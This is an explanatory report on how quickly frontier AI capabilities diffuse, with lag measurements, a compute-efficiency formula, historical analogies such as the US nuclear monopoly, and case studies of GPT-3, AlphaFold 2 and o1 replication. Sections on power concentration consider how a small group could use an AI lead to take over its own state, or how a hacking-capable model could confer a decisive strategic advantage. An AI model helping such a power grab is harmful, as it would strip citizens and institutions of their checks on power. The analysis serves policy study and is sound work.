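# How quickly frontier AI capabilities spread and what that means for power concentration

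## How the length of an AI lead is measured and why it matters for power

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given date. Training one takes so much computing power ("compute") that only a few companies can afford it. When one of them builds a model that can do something new, such as finding security flaws that human experts missed, it is the only organisation with that ability until others match it. The *lag* is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. The lag currently tends to be short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

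If rivals match a new capability that quickly, whether its first owner can turn it into lasting power depends on exactly what spreads and what kind of power the owner wants. It also depends on how one measures the length of the lead, which is less simple than it looks.

### Building, access and use

A capability can spread when another developer gathers the chips, data and staff and trains a comparable model. It can also spread through *access*, when someone can run or query a model, regardless of who built it. *Adoption* is a further step, when people, firms and governments actually use an available model.

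Access to a model can expand overnight if its developer publishes the trained parameters (the "weights"), because anyone can then download, run and modify it. Nobody can take such an open-weight model back. A developer that instead sells the use of its model through an online service can still charge, watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Open weights also let people run models they could not have trained. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier of six to twelve months earlier.

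Adoption often takes longest, because offices have to reorganize their work and armies have to test the technology and train people to use it. But the order isn't fixed. A law firm in Lagos can use a new American model the day it comes out, even though nobody in Nigeria can build one. The seven-month figure for China covers only building models, not how much AI Chinese or American factories use.

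### Three kinds of concentrated power

Power concentration is the gathering of economic, political or military power in a few hands, with weaker checks on its use. AI could cause it in a market, between states, or inside one state, and a lead of the same length matters differently in each case.

A company has power over a market when it can set prices and terms without fear of losing its customers. A technical lead protects the company until those customers can get a comparable model elsewhere. Whether they could train one themselves matters less, because a rival's free download undercuts the company's price either way. Even a lead of a few months may be enough to sign up customers who then stay.

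A state that wants power over other states has to build AI capabilities into its weapons, factories and agencies, which can take years. A seven-month lead could end before the first unit finishes its trials. But a few people can use a hacking tool immediately, and a lead that widened by itself might grow into a "decisive strategic advantage", large enough to let the leader dominate every rival.

A small group of officials, officers or company executives could also use AI to take over its own state and do without the many people whose cooperation rulers normally need. This is the fastest case. A coup can be over in days, so even a lead of a few weeks would outlast it. The lead that matters here is also the group's lead over the courts, the legislature and the rest of the army. If they have no comparable AI at the time, a foreign company catching up months later does little to help them.

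### Counting backwards and forwards

Suppose a developer called Alder scores 60 on a test in September 2025 and 80 in July 2026, when its rival, Birch, releases a model that scores 60. Alder scored 60 ten months earlier, so the *backward-looking lag* is ten months. The *forward-looking lag* is the time Birch will take to reach Alder's current score of 80. If Birch reaches it in March 2028, that lag will have been twenty months, but nobody can know this in July 2026.

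The forward-looking lag is the one that matters for power, because it is the time during which only Alder has its new ability. An observer in July 2026 can measure only the backward-looking lag, so *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), uses that one. It measures the time between a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, first crossing a given score and an open-weight model crossing the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to cross several of these scores, on 12 September 2024, and R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, crossed them on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. That interval is the forward-looking lag as of September and the backward-looking lag as of January.

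Each lag can be dated by the leader's release or by when the follower caught up, and the choice can bias the trend. If lags are dated by the leader's release, the recent entries include only leads that rivals have already closed. Leads that are still open, which may be the longest, are left out, so the lag seems to shrink towards the present. Using the follower's date avoids this bias.

Most measured lags also compare only released models, the *public frontier*. A developer that uses a model in-house for four months before release has a lead four months longer than the public record shows, and those months could be the ones that matter to a group with secret plans. A single figure also averages over very different abilities. Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as one "distance" hides which capabilities followers have really matched.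 A follower half a year behind overall might be level in mathematics and much further behind in hacking.

### Why the leader can stay ahead while capabilities spread

An AI lead can last even when the lag is short. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model in which capabilities spread to everyone but the leader stays ahead.

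The performance a developer gets from a training budget depends on the price of chips, which determines how many operations the money buys, and on the quality of the algorithms, which determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs. Chips and algorithms both improve with time, so the same money buys more performance each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

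On a graph of performance against investment, this progress shifts the whole curve up and to the left. The leftward shift is the *access effect*, in which a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford to train a model that reaches it. "Access" here refers only to building a model, which is narrower than the sense used above. The upward shift is the *performance effect*, in which every budget, including the largest, yields better performance than before.

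Pilz and colleagues consider a large investor, a secondary actor such as a mid-sized company, and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first, none of them can reach some "Capability X". The investor can reach it after one round of progress, the company after two, and the individual after three. But each round that lets a poorer actor reach X also advances the investor's capabilities. In Heim and Pilz's version for a wider audience, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the investor already has a more dangerous capability, Y, when the company reaches X. They call the window before many poorer groups can reproduce X the "critical period".

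How long an AI lead confers power depends on whether that power comes from having capability X or from having the best model. If X is enough to shut down a power grid, for example, its owner has a special advantage only during the critical period. But if power comes from having the best model, the leader can keep it for as long as it stays ahead, even as each of its capabilities spreads to others.

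This pattern breaks down when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more spending can improve little on that. When a leader reaches such a limit, the performance effect stops helping it while the access effect keeps helping everyone else, and its technical lead disappears. The leader may still keep its lead in sales if the market is winner-takes-all. Pilz and colleagues point to customers who would find it costly to leave a familiar set of products, economies of scale funded by early profits, and tactics that shut out smaller firms.

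In zero-sum contests such as trading, lawsuits and the fight for an audience's attention, a small edge can be worth a lot because all the value lies in beating the opponent. War and struggles for political office are somewhat similar, which is a reason to take even a narrow lead more seriously there than in selling office software.

The model assumes constant budgets, equal access to better algorithms, and actors who have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of these assumptions is true. Leaders raise their spending faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders also keep their methods secret. OpenAI described how GPT-2 worked in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Faster spending growth and secrecy both widen the gap. Online services,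 open-weight releases and theft narrow it by giving followers capabilities they could not have trained themselves. The three researchers thought that, on balance, more realistic assumptions strengthened the case for the leaders' outsized role. They made this judgment in 2023, before DeepSeek published the weights of a model so close to the frontier.

### From a compute gap to a lag

The curves in this model have no measured slopes, so they give no dates. A little algebra does.

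Say the leader has *r* times as much compute as the follower, and that the efficiency of algorithms grows by a factor *e* each year. (This *e* is a growth factor, unrelated to the base of natural logarithms.) *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by efficiency, and two models with the same effective compute should be about equally capable. A follower with a fixed compute budget gains a factor *e* every year, or *e*ᵗ after *t* years. It stands where the leader stands today once *e*ᵗ = *r*, and taking logarithms gives

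*t* = ln *r* / ln *e*

If the follower's budget also grows, by a factor *g* a year, its effective compute grows by *e·g*, and

*t* = ln *r* / ln(*e·g*)

With illustrative values of *r* = 10, *e* = 3 and *g* = 4, the follower with the fixed budget needs about 2.1 years, and the one whose budget grows needs about 11 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same calculation in chips, with a threefold efficiency gain each year cutting the number of Nvidia H100s a model needs from 10,000 in 2022 to about 1,000 two years later.

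The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so a hundredfold gap produces only twice the lag of a tenfold one, or 4.2 years or 22 months. If the leader's budget also grows by *g*, the follower stays 11 months behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the same point about compute, noting that a tenfold gap stays tenfold when both sides' compute grows by the same factor.

The formula also shows how much the two kinds of lag can differ. The backward-looking lag is the time the leader took to get from the follower's level to its own, so it depends on how fast the *leader* has been growing. With the numbers above, it is 11 months, whatever the follower does next. The forward-looking lag depends on how fast the *follower* will grow. A follower with a measured lag of 11 months might reach today's frontier in 11 months, or it might have run out of money and need more than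 two years. In the second case, the forward-looking lag also grows over time. After a year of fourfold growth by the leader, the gap is fortyfold, and the follower needs another 3.4 years to reach the level the leader has by then.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that *g*, the growth of the compute used in frontier training runs, has been a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This growth may slow. The total capacity of newly sold AI chips grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that once the top developers hold a much larger share of the world's chips, their compute can hardly grow faster than the total. If *g* fell to 2.5 with *e* at 3, the lag would rise from 11 months to 14. The leader would have the same advantage in compute, but it would last longer because everyone would be moving more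 slowly.

Chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. A follower with a budget fixed in dollars rather than operations would need about a year and a half, instead of the 2.1 years given by the formula above.

Estimates of *e* differ far more. The usual figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It covered only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), by an overlapping team, put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50 depending on which family of Meta's Llama models it used for calibration. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of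 AI progress* also counts later stages of training and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

Other estimates are lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, giving half the weight to the compute needed to run a model rather than train it, and got about 2.5. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes gains of only about 30% a year since 2018 to the core learning algorithms, excluding the original switch to the now standard Transformer design.

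A follower, though, only has to match a level that somebody has already reached. The relevant rate is how fast the compute needed for that level falls, and this can be higher because the follower knows the level is possible and can train on the stronger model's outputs ("distillation"). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the smallest amount of compute that has sufficed for each level of a benchmark index. It finds that this amount falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The post's overall guess, which also weighs earlier studies, is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The method is shaky, because the rates for single levels in the post's own results table run from about 2 to nearly 30,000 a year. A critic in the comments took the wide spread of results as a sign that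 the method is unreliable and added that newer models may owe some of their scores to training aimed at the tests, but agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low for catching up.

The table puts these values into the formula for a tenfold gap in compute.

| Source of the estimate | *e* per year | Lag with a fixed compute budget | Lag with a budget growing 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (core algorithms only) | 1.3 | 8.8 years | 15 months |
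| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 2.5 years | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues (pre-training, 2012–2023) | 3 | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues (combined benchmarks) | 6 | 15 months | 8 months |
| Epoch AI (best guess) | 10 | 12 months | 7 months |
| MIRI (catch-up) | 20 | 9 months | 6 months |

The dispute about *e* hardly matters for a follower that can keep pace with the leader's spending, because the lag is between 6 and 15 months either way. For a follower that can't, such as a university, a small state or a criminal gang, the lag ranges from nine months to almost nine years. It may be even longer if efficiency gains are smaller for smaller training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that for runs of 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, compared with thousands at the frontier. Runs of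 that size are far too small to produce a useful model, so it is uncertain how much of this penalty applies to real small developers. In practice, many of them will wait until they can download a model rather than train their own.

By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, less than any figure in the table. The measured gap may be smaller because open-weight developers are less than a factor of ten behind in compute, because benchmark scores overstate their models' abilities, or because they get something from the leaders that the formula leaves out.

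## How long the first owners of earlier technologies stayed ahead

Nobody can yet say how long today's AI leads will last, because many followers are still catching up. With older technologies, most followers have already caught up, so economists and historians can measure how long the lead lasted. Their estimates range from a few weeks to more than a century, depending largely on what they count as catching up.

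### How technologies reached other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, including steamships, the telegraph, cars and the internet. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Historical records often don't give the year a technology first reached a country, so the two economists inferred it from how the technology's use grew. In their model, use rises steeply at first, because each new version of the technology adds a lot when there are few others, and then settles into a steadier trend. A country whose curve is still bending sharply in 1920 must have started later than one whose curve has straightened out by then.

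Merchant shipping is an example of the method's results. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) put the arrival of steam and motor ships at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Lags are measured from the invention, so even the United States had a lag of 25 years. Argentina was 55 years behind the United States, and Nigeria was 146 years behind.

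The lags vary widely. The draft found a standard deviation of 39 years, and differences between technologies explained three times as much of the variation as differences between countries. Newer technologies spread faster, with the average lag falling by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. The method needs data from the years when the curve was bending, and it gave plausible and precise dates for only 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs.

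A technology can arrive in a country and still be little used there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) therefore estimates arrival and intensity of use separately. On a graph of telephone lines relative to GDP, for example, later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and lighter use shifts it down. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average arrival lag was 42 years. The average for individual technologies ranged from 130 years for spinning machinery invented in 1779 to 6 years for the internet.

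Adoption lags shrank by 0.76% for each later year of invention in Western countries and by 1.06% in the rest of the world. But the gap in how intensively countries used technologies widened. Non-Western countries used the average technology at 47% of the Western level, and their relative use was about 0.5% lower for each later year of invention. At that rate, it would be about 40% lower for a technology invented in 1920 than for one invented in 1820. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a model of economic growth, it reproduced three quarters of the widening in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. A country can therefore get new technologies sooner after their invention than it used to and still fall further behind.

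This may be changing for digital technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies. The average lag across them is 41 years, but the lag for 4G mobile networks is only two. The study also found the gap in intensity closing for technologies invented after 1990, with developing countries 35% ahead of advanced ones in 4G. But the only post-1990 technologies in its data are three generations of mobile network, and the figures count the people living within reach of a signal. They don't measure how many of those people own a phone or what their employers do with the network.

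### How firms copied each other's products

Competing firms follow much faster than countries, partly because they struggle to keep secrets from each other. A 1985 study of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how the product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

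Knowledge takes longer to appear in a rival's own work. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traced it through citations and found that the most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

Mansfield had already measured the cost of copying in a 1981 study with Schwartz and Wagner. They studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Imitators had copied 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of copying the other 14. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that, on average, legal imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long. The costs included research, a prototype, the factory and the start of marketing.

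Costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, the imitator's costs were either below 40% of the innovator's or above 90%. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how, gained over years of related work, that no patent disclosed. Patents gave less protection than one might expect. They raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11% (about 30% for prescription drugs), and rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

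An innovator's lead depends on when an imitator starts as well as how long it takes to copy the product, because the two firms' work can overlap. Suppose a firm launches a product four years after deciding to develop it. If a rival hears of the decision after 18 months, starts at once and needs 70% as long, or 2.8 years, it launches about four months after the innovator. If the rival instead waits for the launch and then needs a year to find out how the product works before starting, it launches 3.8 years after the innovator. The rival takes 2.8 years to develop its copy in both cases, but the later start makes the innovator's lead more than ten times as long.

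Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time from first commercial sale to the entry of later competitors for 46 major new products in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the decline mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which took away the pioneer's cost advantage. Growing markets also contributed by making entry more attractive. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a review of research on pioneering firms, likewise concludes that rivals seem to respond sooner than they used to, with both imitations and substitutes.

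A pioneer that survives can keep an advantage in market share long after it loses its monopoly. In 34 categories of frequently bought consumer goods, *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* found that a longer head start gave the pioneer a larger advantage in market share, and that the second firm needed more than two decades to eliminate it. The pattern of pioneers holding larger shares applies to brands that survived, so it doesn't account for pioneers that went bankrupt.

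### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever made, but it didn't come to dominate its main rival. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

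One reason is that the United States had very few bombs during its monopoly. As late as 1948 it had fewer than 100, most with a yield of around 20 kilotons, comparable to the bombs dropped on Japan. The B-29 and B-36 bombers that would have carried them were slow compared with the new jet fighters, and many might never have reached their targets. The Soviet army could also have responded to an attack by advancing into Western Europe, where American forces had shrunk since the war.

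American leaders also showed restraint. Their public was tired of fighting, and the Soviet Union had been an ally until 1945. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs, but the Soviet government rejected the terms.

Some people at the time thought the United States should press its advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann, who became a RAND Corporation consultant in 1948, favoured a preventive war. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* recounts that he was confident Soviet spies had obtained many details of the bomb's design, and that he expected war to become inevitable once the Soviet Union had its own arsenal. It also raises the possibility that the United States could have stopped the Soviet bomb programme but chose not to.

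Von Neumann's position is a good reason not to treat the episode as proof that a four-year lead is harmless. A more ruthless government might have threatened war to prevent a Soviet test, and the threat would have become more credible as the stockpile grew. But the case that the United States would have won such a war is weak for most of the period. It spent most of its four-year lead turning a working device into a usable force, and it had enough bombs for a major campaign only near the end, if at all.

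Espionage shortened that lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The stolen design could replace only part of the work, because the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. The whole American project had cost up to 0.4% of national income in its most expensive year.

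### Other strategic races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared several such races in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that surpass humans, to gauge how large a lead one AI project might have. He gives these years for the two superpowers.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap between the years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1 |
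| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 1 |
| Human launch | 1961 | 1961 | 0 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 5 |

The length of some of these gaps depends considerably on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union tested a fusion device in 1953, but it got most of its energy from fission. The Soviets first tested the more powerful two-stage type of bomb in 1955, three years after the Americans. Yuri Gagarin went into space 23 days before the first American, Alan Shepard, but Shepard's flight was suborbital, and the United States took ten months to match Gagarin's orbit of the Earth. AI benchmark scores raise the same problem, since two models can pass the same test without being equally capable.

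The gap between two superpowers is also much shorter than the wait for anyone else. In 1965, eight years after Sputnik, France became the third country to launch its own satellite. China became the third to launch a person in 2003, 42 years after the first human spaceflight. Britain got long-range missiles more quickly by buying American Polaris missiles, which went to sea on British submarines in 1968. Like someone who rents or downloads an AI model today, Britain gained the capability without the ability to build it.

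The table also includes only achievements that the second superpower eventually matched. Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has sent people there since. The Soviet Union couldn't get its large rocket to work and gave up in the 1970s. A lead can last for half a century if rivals stop trying, so the short gaps in the table partly reflect how much the two governments were willing to spend.

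### Falling prices and the S-shaped curve

Most people and organisations wait until a new technology is cheap rather than racing to get it early. Two patterns describe how long the wait may be.

Moore's law began as an observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, about how many transistors manufacturers could fit on a chip. This number has doubled about every two years for long periods, which is about a 32-fold increase per decade. Economists apply the name more loosely to any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year.

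Wright's law links cost to experience. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. If the 1,000th unit of a product costs $100, then the 2,000th costs $80, the 4,000th $64 and the 8,000th about $51. In general, the cost of unit *n* is

*C*(*n*) = *C*(1) · *n*⁻ᵇ

where *b* is about 0.32 for a 20% reduction per doubling.

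Wright's law and Moore's law can predict the same fall in price when output grows at a steady rate. If the total number produced grows by 40% a year, it doubles roughly every two years, and Wright's law gives a price that falls by about 10% a year, just as Moore's law would with the right percentage. But the two laws have different implications for the leader. If a firm learns only from its own production, one that has made 8,000 units can sell at $51 while a rival that has made 1,000 must charge $100. If the lessons spread through the industry, both firms' costs fall together and the leader loses this advantage. Agarwal and Gort's explanation for the shrinking lead amounts to saying that a growing share of these lessons spread over the twentieth century.

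A smoothly falling price can produce an uneven pattern of adoption. Suppose a machine costs $8,000 and its price halves every two years. The typical potential user values it at $1,000, about two thirds value it at between $500 and $2,000, and the values form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Each user buys as soon as the price falls to what the machine is worth to them.

| Year | Price | Share of potential users who have bought |
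|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | $4,000 | 2% |
| 4 | $2,000 | 16% |
| 6 | $1,000 | 50% |
| 8 | $500 | 84% |
| 10 | $250 | 98% |

The price halves at every step, but the share follows an S-curve over time. It barely moves in the first two years, rises by 34 percentage points between years 4 and 6, and levels off at the end. Early figures for such a technology can be misleading, since a product with 2% adoption in year 2 looks like it is for a small elite, yet half the market has it four years later. Prices for AI models have fallen much faster than in this example.

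Economists often describe the S with a logistic curve,

*Y*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + *e*⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇᵗ⁾)

where *Y* is the share of adopters at time *t*, *L* the share at which adoption finally stops, *b* the speed and *a* the position of the curve in time. (Here *e* is the base of natural logarithms and *b* is unrelated to Wright's exponent.) Adoption reaches half its final level when *t* = −*a*/*b*. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest in 1957.

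Adoption can also follow this shape without a falling price. In the "epidemic" models that Fink and colleagues describe, people learn about a technology from those who already use it. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and it slows again once few people are left to persuade. In that case, demonstrations and training would speed adoption more than price cuts would. Firms can also wait years to adopt an available, profitable technology because they would have to replace equipment or learn new methods. Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in the coal, steel, railway and brewing industries to start using an important new technique.

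Each adopter also counts only once in the S-curve, however little it uses the technology. When economists measure the amount of use instead, as Comin and Hobijn did, the S shape usually disappears, because adopters keep buying more machines and using them for more things long after everyone has started.

### Which of these lags resembles an AI lead

The time whole countries took to adopt earlier technologies is the poorest comparison for the time it takes to match a frontier model. Most countries that adopted the car never built a car industry, and electricity needed power stations and wires before anyone could use it. A new AI model reaches its users over networks that many of them already have. The long lags may still be relevant to the gap between states, because even after a technology had arrived, countries differed widely in how much they used it, and those differences were growing.

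The nuclear case seems closer to AI, since it involved a secret project, a rival state and spies, though theft would help an AI rival more. Stolen bomb designs were useless without plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished capability and needs only enough computers to run it. Theft could therefore end an AI monopoly far sooner than the American nuclear monopoly ended. But a state that had to build its own chip industry before it could train a model might take longer than the Soviet Union took to build a bomb.

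An AI leader also has an advantage the United States lacked, because it can run as many copies of a new model as its chips allow on the day training ends. The United States had to make its bombs one at a time. Hacking needs no new weapons or trained soldiers, so if the model is good at it, a lead of a few months could give the developer more usable power than the United States had in the first years of its nuclear monopoly.

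A company that trains a model to match a competitor's is in much the same position as the imitators Mansfield studied. It knows that such a model can be built, can hire people who have built one and can study the competitor's product. It may even avoid the expense of building a new plant, because it can train one model after another in the same data centre. But secret know-how can still make copying as expensive as inventing, as it did for one in seven of the products Mansfield studied, and the leading AI developers have become much more secretive about their methods.

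Agarwal and Gort's measure, the time a pioneer has a product to itself, is therefore the closest to an AI lead. It shrank from 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years around 1977, halving about every 23 years. At that rate, it would now be about ten months. This trend rests on only two averages and 46 products. Still, AI leads of several months are roughly in line with it, so they don't necessarily mean that AI is unusually easy to copy.

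## How long rivals took to copy GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1

If the trend in earlier products still holds, a pioneer in AI should have about ten months before a competitor arrives. Three AI breakthroughs are documented well enough to compare with that figure: the language model GPT-3 (2020), the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 (2020) and the reasoning model o1 (2024). Rivals came close to matching each one in less than ten months, but outsiders waited almost two years for a comparable copy of GPT-3.

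### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in late May 2020. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples of the task. Ben Cottier traced its imitators in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), drawing on papers and conversations with people who had built such models.

Cottier counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text in the same way, used all its parameters for every word and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. The compute threshold ruled out PanGu-α, a Chinese model with more parameters than GPT-3 but only about a sixth of the training compute. By September 2022, thirteen models qualified, including GPT-3.

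The first model to beat GPT-3 was Gopher, which Google's sister company DeepMind finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May. DeepMind had already begun scaling up its language models in late 2019. It didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, so the public lag was 18 months. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back its paper by nine months and that OpenAI had held back GPT-3's by four, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

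Meta was the first developer to deliberately replicate GPT-3. It released OPT-175B in early May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier counted a model as a replica if it had the same design as the original and scored within 2% of it. Cottier set that margin partly because Meta had described the two models as comparable, so meeting it isn't independent evidence that they were equally good.

Researchers had to apply for OPT-175B's weights, but by July 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a similar model from an international collaboration. Running BLOOM for a day cost about $240 in computing and could produce 150 million words. But in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody had yet put a clearly better model online for immediate download.

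Copying GPT-3 cost far less than inventing it.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are Cottier's central estimates, and the ones for GPT-3 are rough. The 90% range for GPT-3's final training run is $5 million to $33 million, just above the $4.6 million given earlier. On the central estimates, Meta spent 12% as much on compute as OpenAI had, whereas the costs of Mansfield's imitators were 65% of the innovator's. Meta used newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used.

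Meta also worked quickly once it began. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the same study, Cottier puts the time from project start to finished model at 78 days, including 33 days for the training run. Meta published about four months later, so it didn't start the project until roughly 16 months into the 23-month gap.

The cost of compute was the main obstacle for most would-be imitators. A typical project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. The second obstacle was a lack of engineering skill, because large training runs often fail and few people knew how to keep hundreds of chips working together. More money could partly make up for less skill. Cottier estimates that with a total compute budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a team could afford more mistakes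 and might need only about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 but lacked the money and chips to do so. In early 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Even that model depended on free computing from CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted to test its hardware. BLOOM needed a sponsor too, and French research agencies provided about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. Free software from Nvidia and Microsoft made the engineering easier for several of these projects, including Meta's.

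Google and DeepMind already had the money and staff to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier thinks they weren't convinced that making language models bigger was worth the cost. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, mostly because it had other priorities.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape of a single protein in the laboratory can take years. At the end of 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes more accurately than any earlier method at CASP14, a contest to predict unpublished protein structures. DeepMind explained the program in a half-hour talk and didn't say whether or when it would let other scientists use it.

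A group at the University of Washington decided to build its own. One postdoctoral researcher, Minkyung Baek, led the work, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold* (2021). Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas they took from the talk:

- feed the network the sequences of related proteins directly, instead of statistics calculated from them
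- use "attention", which lets the network relate parts of the chain that are far apart
- process the sequence and a map of distances between its parts on two parallel tracks that exchange information
- adjust the positions of the atoms directly, with a network that handles rotated molecules consistently
- train all of this together, from the input sequence to the final shape

The talk left out the detailed architecture and the training methods, so the group tried many ways of connecting the parts. Its own design, which added a third track for the three-dimensional shape, worked best. The resulting program, RoseTTAFold, was running in a continuous public test from 15 May 2021, five and a half months after CASP14, and beat every other server there over the following five weeks. The paper came out on 15 July, which gives the usually quoted lag of about seven months.

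RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. Using a published chart, Epoch AI put the average score for matching a protein's true shape at 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. It also estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train, using 64 chips for four weeks. Baek and colleagues thought the gap might be due to their limited hardware, which restricted the size of the models they could try. DeepMind had also spent days of computing on individual predictions, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on a gaming card after finding the related sequences.

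The laboratory behind RoseTTAFold had come second at CASP14, and the protein structures needed for training were in a public database. A small academic team could therefore approach AlphaFold 2's accuracy with a modest number of chips, but could not have come similarly close to GPT-3. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, so scientists could then use the more accurate program.

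### From o1 to R1

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing, often trying several approaches and checking its steps, before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and that the model did better with more training and more time to think. It didn't publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Months later, Synthesis AI's *Large Reasoning Models* surveyed the attempts at replication and noted that there was still no definitive account of how OpenAI's models worked.

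DeepSeek released a preview of its own model in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview. *Reasoning Revealed* describes its performance as comparable. DeepSeek released the full R1, with downloadable weights and a description of the method, on 20 January 2025. The 4.3-month lag given earlier is the time between o1-preview and this full release.

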